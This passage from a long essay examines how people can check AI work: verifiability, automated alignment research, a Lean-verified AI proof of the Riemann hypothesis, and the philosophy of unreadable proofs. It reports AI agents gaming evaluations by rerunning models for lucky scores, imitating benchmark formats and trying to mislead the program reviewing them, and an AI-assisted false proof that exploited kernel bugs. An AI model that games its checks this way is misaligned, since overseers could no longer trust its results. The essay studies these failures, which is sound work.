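- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

One task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles problems like this by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on those that score well. Wei argues that the law holds because quick, reliable checks let a neural network take many learning steps, each with a clear signal about what worked.

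Wei accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. It can take longer to check every fact in an essay than to write it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics contest, and a good set of test cases saves having to read a program line by line.

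The law is only a rule of thumb, since nobody has a unit for verifiability that would make "proportional" precise, but it fits AI's recent successes in mathematics. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that people chose for being checkable, which is the same weakness Wentworth found in intuitions about NP. An easy check can also leave a lot out. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson can't see whether it leaks private messages.

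Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. If he is right, an AI's record of proofs and contest victories is weak evidence about the quality of its policy advice. Some ability may carry over from one kind of task to the other, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for research that people judge badly. They say that current models write well, but that people can judge writing fairly reliably and so can train models on it directly. People also can't directly measure how well an ability has carried over to a task if they can't grade the results.

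### Checking alignment research done by AI

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue, and they often fail to agree. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

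Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, and suggests using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual part. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help. One reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more pessimistic, and argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. AI companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by their revenue, and they can recover from failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

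Experiments in 2026 showed that AI can do well on alignment problems that come with a score. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. The score was easy to check, but it could not establish that the methods would work elsewhere.

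In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a more demanding set of checks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents trained small models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks without significantly harming its general abilities, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden. In all ten cases, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

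The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas. But this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had run the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals, but none of those attempts reached the top three. The check on general abilities was rather coarse. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by as much as 12 percentage points, but the samples were so small that only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably have counted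 as failures.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. New or rare failures may have no benchmark at all. Somebody also has to judge from all the scores together whether a new model is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues think this judgement could be badly wrong even if every individual study is correct.

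One reason is that the studies may share an assumption. Suppose developers initially see a 50 per cent chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten studies each produce a result that is four times as likely if it is not. If the studies are independent, the risk falls below one in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and are worthless if that theory is wrong. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, the risk is about 5 per cent, roughly 50,000 times higher.

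AI agents make this problem worse, because copies of the same model tend to share the same blind spots and can produce far more studies than people can read. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for supervising AI don't deal with these shared blind spots satisfactorily. One of their suggestions is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second AI would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original research the new studies had preserved.

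## Computer-checked AI proofs that nobody could read

Much of alignment research is hard to check because nobody can say precisely what a correct result would be. Mathematicians can usually specify this for their problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was the clearest test so far of whether people can check an AI's work without understanding it.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some that are easy to describe. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the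 release consisted of 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, with about 17 million lines and no comments. A four-page note gave only fragments of the argument. Alpöge also had a prose version, drafted with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

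Johan Commelin's team had already used Lean to check a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, because Scholze had lingering doubts about it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had devised the argument himself, so at least one person could explain how it worked.

### How a proof checker works

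Lean treats proofs as a kind of program. Each statement corresponds to a data type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof f of "for every whole number n, if n is a multiple of 4, then n is even" is a function. It takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. If a is a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, then f(12, a) is a proof that 12 is even.

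To check this, a program only has to confirm that a is the type of object that f takes. If someone submits f(14, a) as a proof that 14 is even, the program rejects it because a is a proof about 12. It does so even though 14 is even, since it tests only whether the proof is valid.

A small program called the kernel checks every formal proof in Lean this way. It also checks a few other kinds of step, such as replacing a term by its definition. Authors rarely write out all the steps. They use tactics, programs that search for the steps and fill them in. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In complexity theory terms, the finished proof is a certificate and the kernel is the verifier.

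Authors can also leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add their own axioms. An author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can therefore list every axiom a theorem depends on. Alpöge's release has five main theorems, one of which is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein confirmed that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

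### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. They appear in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the joint statement answers them one by one.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This statement comes from work published in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) more than a year before the proof. In ordinary notation, the statement is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number such as −2 or −4.

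Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests what each condition does by removing it. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The statement also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler's first version did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, the formal statement without this exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the versions with and without the exception are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

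The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can turn all of it into complete proofs without errors. Dozens of people reported that Alpöge's code did, and that they obtained the same file of finished proof steps. Compiling takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked Buzzard to look at the proof, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't comment on it until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

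Next, Buzzard asks whether the code proves the stated theorem. An author could redefine a term somewhere in the 175,187 files so that a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" becomes trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools then compared this statement with that of the theorem in Alpöge's release, and the two statements matched. One of the tools, Reservoir's *Comparator*, runs untrusted code in isolation and can also pass the proof to a second kernel.

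The last risk is that the proof exploits a fault in the kernel. The volunteers exported the finished proof as inert data, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted it. In Rubinstein's own run, an independent kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five main results depend.

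Some of the slowest checks were still running after the joint statement appeared. According to Maier, Comparator had not finished the kernel stages of its run on the main proof by the morning of 22 November. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, with about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. In Rubinstein's test, Comparator ran on this version for five hours, and all six kernels accepted it.

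### A bug in the kernel

Buzzard had good reason to ask about faults in the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a proof of anything that used this trick.

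De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the trick worked because the kernel did not fully check one complicated kind of definition. Lean's logical rules forbid the step that Kumar's proof used, so the fault was in the program, not the rules. An honest author would have been unlikely to run into the bug, because other parts of Lean catch the error before it reaches the kernel. Someone had to bypass those parts and send the definition to the kernel directly. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

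Comparator did not prevent the exploit, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). The second kernel, nanoda, did make the check that the official kernel lacked, but a slightly outdated version of it had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

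People found several other bugs that summer, often with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one. An OpenAI system that specialises in computer security found more in the official kernel, and nanoda caught them all. However, the Lean Language Reference describes another bug that let a false proof past both kernels.

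Independent checkers protect much better against accidents than against attacks. If two checkers each miss one accidental error in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a million. But an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can build a false proof that passes both every time. Protection against attacks depends on how hard such bugs are to find and whether users install the latest fixes.

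Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Lean's official guidance is more cautious. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends using Comparator for them. The precaution was sensible for Alpöge's release because some of its code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks, which left the kernel as the only safeguard.

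### Checkers with proofs of their own

Because of the summer's bugs, Breitner, who works on Lean, concluded that people needed a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. He supervised Claude as it wrote one, called con-leche, and proved it consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof about con-leche translates Lean into set theory, roughly as follows.

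1. Each data type in Lean becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set.
2. A statement becomes a set with one member if it is true and the empty set if it is false.
3. Whenever con-leche accepts a proof, the translated proof is a member of the set for the statement it proves.
4. A contradiction becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

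The joint statement says that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, cannot accept a false proof "relative to set theory", meaning on the assumption that set theory is free of contradictions. This set theory is slightly stronger than the usual one. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms remain consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino also show that Lean's logic and this stronger set theory prove the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of this kind, so a valid Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof in this set theory exists too.

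Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Con-leche partly answers the objection that every verifier needs another verifier. Its proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but the official Lean kernel, which has no such proof, checked that proof. A bug in Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a working program, could also make con-leche go wrong. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used a tool for verifying Rust programs to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

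A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche. Claude helped to write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, so a suspicious reader might give less weight to con-leche's result, but nanoda predates this work and has a different author. Having six kernels is less reassuring than it seems, because one of the others, lean4lean, follows the official kernel closely and had the same bug in July.

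The result is still not absolutely certain, because the chips could fail or set theory could turn out to be inconsistent. But mathematicians accept similar risks when they read an ordinary proof, and they also risk overlooking a mistake. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

Size may become a more practical problem. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and concludes that the present way of using outside kernels will not scale that far.

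### What people still have to read

Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. For the shorter version of the Riemann proof, Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines that a person has to read, or 24 with the list of axioms. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains that an intermediate result, however odd, cannot make the final theorem false once the kernel has accepted the whole proof. A person therefore needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

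Anyone who wants to rely on the proof therefore needs only to understand a short statement and trust a few small programs, rather than follow 17 million lines. Understanding the statement requires knowing both mathematics and Lean's conventions. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because it is grammatical.

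People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Mickus and Petkevičius use the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all nonnegative numbers a and b. If an AI adds the condition that both numbers are at least 1, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the new version, even though the new version leaves out cases such as a = 1/2.

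The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had already examined its definition in Mathlib. Mathlib does not yet have the definitions needed for many other theorems. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. These include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

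He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is therefore good evidence against some mistakes. But if a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so someone still has to read the definitions.

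OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows that Lean code accompanying a paper may guarantee little. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive, but it is not the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so only readers who assumed that it did could be misled. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

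Mickus and Petkevičius found similar gaps when they examined an online project on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five of its ten parts were marked as proved, with no steps missing from the proofs. The kernel had checked all five correctly, but only three established the full claim. The other two covered special cases.

AI can help compare formal and informal statements, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace people. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study in which Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether Lean code had captured results from papers. Of the results it approved, 17.9 per cent were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the results that the code did capture. Using a second AI for this task also means trusting an AI's judgement again, which the kernel had made unnecessary.

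### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Many AI-assisted results come as a written proof with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful check of the Lean version may reveal nothing about the written proof.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

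This is a natural outcome of how such translations work. The AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel tests whether the code proves the theorem. Nothing in this process tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

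These differences cast doubt on whether anyone has checked the written proof. They don't show that it is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues expressly make no claim about that. They also don't cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, provided that its formal statement is the right one.

The paper also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because resolving an ambiguity in a mathematical text can require solving arbitrarily hard problems. As with Rice's theorem, this limits what a single method can do for all texts, but it doesn't prevent experts from agreeing on what 24 particular lines mean.

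Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's release avoided the problem of mismatched proofs because it had no written proof. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. It was 940 pages long, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. The draft was easier to criticise because people could read it, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. He added a note to say so.

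The problem of matching will return as people write explanations of the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's draft, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it fully proves. The kernels have checked only the Lean proof, so human readers will have to check the draft.

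## Whether a correct but unintelligible proof gives knowledge

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard assumes that the theorem is true. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people can know that a theorem is true from a proof nobody has read.

Knowing that a theorem is true differs from knowing why it is true and from being able to use it on other problems. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means being able to make it "fit in your brain" and work the result out again from the underlying idea. If someone reports that 131 times 137 is four million, a calculator will give the right answer, 17,947. But a person who knows why the product of two odd numbers is always odd can reject four million at once, and can catch many other mistakes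 in the same way.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They assumed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent over a month confirming that the smallest map could not contain any of them. Kempe's mistaken proof of 1879 used only four cases, which he could check by hand.

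Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's story about an early talk at Berkeley on the proof of the four-color theorem. In the story, people over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculations.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". They had traditionally expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable (a person can go through it and check it). Nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Believing the theorem therefore also required believing that carefully written programs reliably give true results, and the evidence for that comes from experience with machines. Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem, but only in the way scientists know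 the result of an experiment.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof even if some readers can't follow it, and Teller thought the same was true of a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that long calculations had always relied on experience, whether people or machines did them. Secco and Pereira add that Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses, for checking every step and for taking in the proof as a whole. A proof checker can check every step for people, but it can't give them a grasp of the whole proof.

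Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that believing the theorem does not require a premise about machines. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains his reasoning with an analogy to memory. A mathematician who proved a lemma in the morning may use it in the afternoon because she remembers proving it. She is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. Relying on it isn't an experiment on her brain, and her paper doesn't need a premise about how reliable it is. Burge thought that people may rely in the same way on a program that carries out reasoning they understand and could in principle do themselves.

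Burge did not extend this to a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius had always been right before, that would be good evidence for the next claim, but Duede and Davey do not think it would give people mathematical knowledge. They treat AI models the same way. But if a model also writes a formal proof, and a checker that people understand accepts it, they think people do gain mathematical knowledge. This holds even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and nobody knows how the model found it, because the knowledge comes from the checker.

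By this standard, people would know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The four-colour theorem has met the standard since 2005. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui 2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier completed a proof that year that the kernel of the Coq proof assistant could check. Even someone who sides with Tymoczko can be far more confident in the theorem than in 1976, because the premise that the machine works correctly now concerns a small, general-purpose program that many people have tested. Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of knowledge a computer's proof gives, but either kind is enough for most practical purposes.

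### Belief and understanding as social achievements

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that no proof is believed for its logic alone. In their view, a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They were mainly attacking program verification, which produces formal proofs that software meets its specification. Such proofs are long and mechanical, so nobody reads them, and they never go through the process that makes theorems believable.

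The history of mathematics since then supports this only in part. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. Hales's team settled the question in 2014 by finishing a formal proof. Fukui also describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Nobody had noticed, because people seldom check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

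*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends part of the 1979 argument. One can test a specification against another formal specification, but eventually a person has to judge, without another specification to compare it with, whether the symbols mean what people intended.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that he thought the four-colour proof caused controversy because people wanted to understand the theorem, and that few seriously doubted it. He compared them to people new to computers who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that a list of answers isn't what they wanted. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics.

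He also thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and less because they check formal steps. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts soon judged from its high-level ideas that the proof was basically correct, but a referee's questions then exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The experts were right that the approach would work, but they had missed the gap despite understanding the ideas.

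Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote his essay without this context. Thurston expected programs for writing formal proofs to become standard tools, and he was not against such proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience.

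Correct results can hold a field back, as Thurston found early in his career after he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, though plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on his papers, which few readers had the background to follow, and partly on the lack of credit left for others to win. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent about 1,200 people notes that tried to convey his thinking, and many of them ran seminars on the notes.

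### Objections to the proofs of 2026

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs need to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. A proof gives its readers reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because they can in principle check it themselves.

The dispute is partly about the word "proof". In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A complete Lean proof largely fits this definition. But Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system, so the definition doesn't describe what mathematicians normally share with one another. Duede also co-authored the 2024 argument that a checker can give people knowledge of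 a theorem whose proof they can't read. The two positions are consistent if the Lean files establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but lack other things people want from a proof.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the standard he recommends, he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a machine that plays the sceptic. A human sceptic also learns from the exchange. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points comes to see why this is impossible.

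People who believe the Riemann proof rely on authority to different degrees. Someone who has only read the joint statement is taking other people's word for it. Andrew Sutherland, who compiled the files and ran an independent kernel on the result, relies much less on testimony. Fukui stresses that anyone with a suitable computer can repeat these steps, whatever their reputation. Friedman's standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. Thurston describes mathematicians routinely citing accepted theorems without reading all the papers behind them, and no referee read the whole original classification of the finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles.

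DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors from 1979, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They object that formal definitions may be wrong, that the checker needs checking, and that an unreadable proof is of little use.

Euler's formula for solids with flat faces shows how hard definitions can be. The formula says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. This holds for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no formal way to exclude these shapes, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to settle on the right definition. A sound proof checker would have helped Euler, because it would have rejected any proof of the formula that used a definition including the picture frame.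 A definition that is too narrow is a greater danger, because people might think the proof covered more solids than it did.

DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Riemann proof is a clear counterexample. They also list the AI model among the things that people have to trust, but the kernel tests a finished proof the same way whoever wrote it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends using language models as fallible generators of proofs for this reason. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about shared libraries is better founded. If the checkers accepted one false lemma, it could support any number of false theorems, and people are less likely to notice if nobody reads the proofs.

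Their last objection is that an unreadable proof, even if correct, conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. But a single bit can be very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the guarantee is unconditional, and people who use the test don't need to know why the hypothesis holds. However, nobody can adapt the proof's methods to a different problem before working out what they are. Mathematicians have long valued second proofs for this sort of reason, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found half a century after the first one.

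STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the organisers did this because AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, and they don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their results. Every submission for 2027 must include a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author appears on screen and explains the work. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

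Even with a video, a paper must contain all its proofs, and the authors can't use the video to correct an error, since a fluent speaker can explain a wrong argument well. DeMillo and Lipton propose a similar test for AI companies, in which a company sends someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain one result and take questions from the audience.

### What a safety decision needs

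In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) decides when a system's opacity matters by using a distinction from philosophy of science between how people come up with a claim and how they justify it. An opaque system can help people come up with a claim without weakening its justification, as long as the justification doesn't rely on the system.

In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They found which three measurements mattered most to the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. Specially constructed knots refuted the first version, so they revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't mention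 the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the network made its predictions.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether an automatic drug pump is safe to use, and an AI has written both the pump's software and a formal proof that the pump never exceeds the maximum dose. The hospital needs to know that the proven claim is true, but it doesn't need to understand why the proof works or reuse its methods.

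But it does need to understand the statement and its assumptions. The proof might assume a particular concentration of the drug, and would then guarantee nothing about a stronger solution. A careful reader could find this assumption in the formal statement. An engineer who knew why the pump was safe would be more likely to notice if the statement left out something important, such as air in the tube. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) notes that in physics, too, a formal check doesn't explain why an effect occurs. It suggests having people rederive manageable pieces of a long machine proof by familiar methods.

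Understanding a proof also protects against faulty checkers. People found the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture by examining how the disproof worked. If they had trusted every accepted proof without examining it, the bug might have lasted much longer.

Without a formal check, understanding may be the only way to find out whether a claim is true. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that one step had a gap that no small change could repair, but Mochizuki rejected their reading. A journal published the proof in 2021 after refereeing, but Fukui notes that mathematicians as a community have not accepted it.

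A sense of understanding can also be wrong. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but found no error, and advised him to formalise it in Lean. When he tried, he had to state the last step as a separate claim, and saw that his manuscript didn't prove it.

Many important decisions rely on claims that no kernel can check. Duede gives the example of a medical diagnosis that comes straight from an opaque model. The model's past accuracy is some evidence that the diagnosis is right. But a doctor who can't tell what the diagnosis is based on will struggle to judge whether this patient differs in some important way from the patients the model diagnosed correctly.

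## Checking when correctness depends on human judgment

The correctness of a medical diagnosis and the fairness of a rota have no formal specification, so only human judgment can settle whether an answer is right. Complexity theorists represent the human judges as an oracle that answers questions but can't be inspected. A review is then a computation that follows written instructions and, at some steps, asks the oracle a question.

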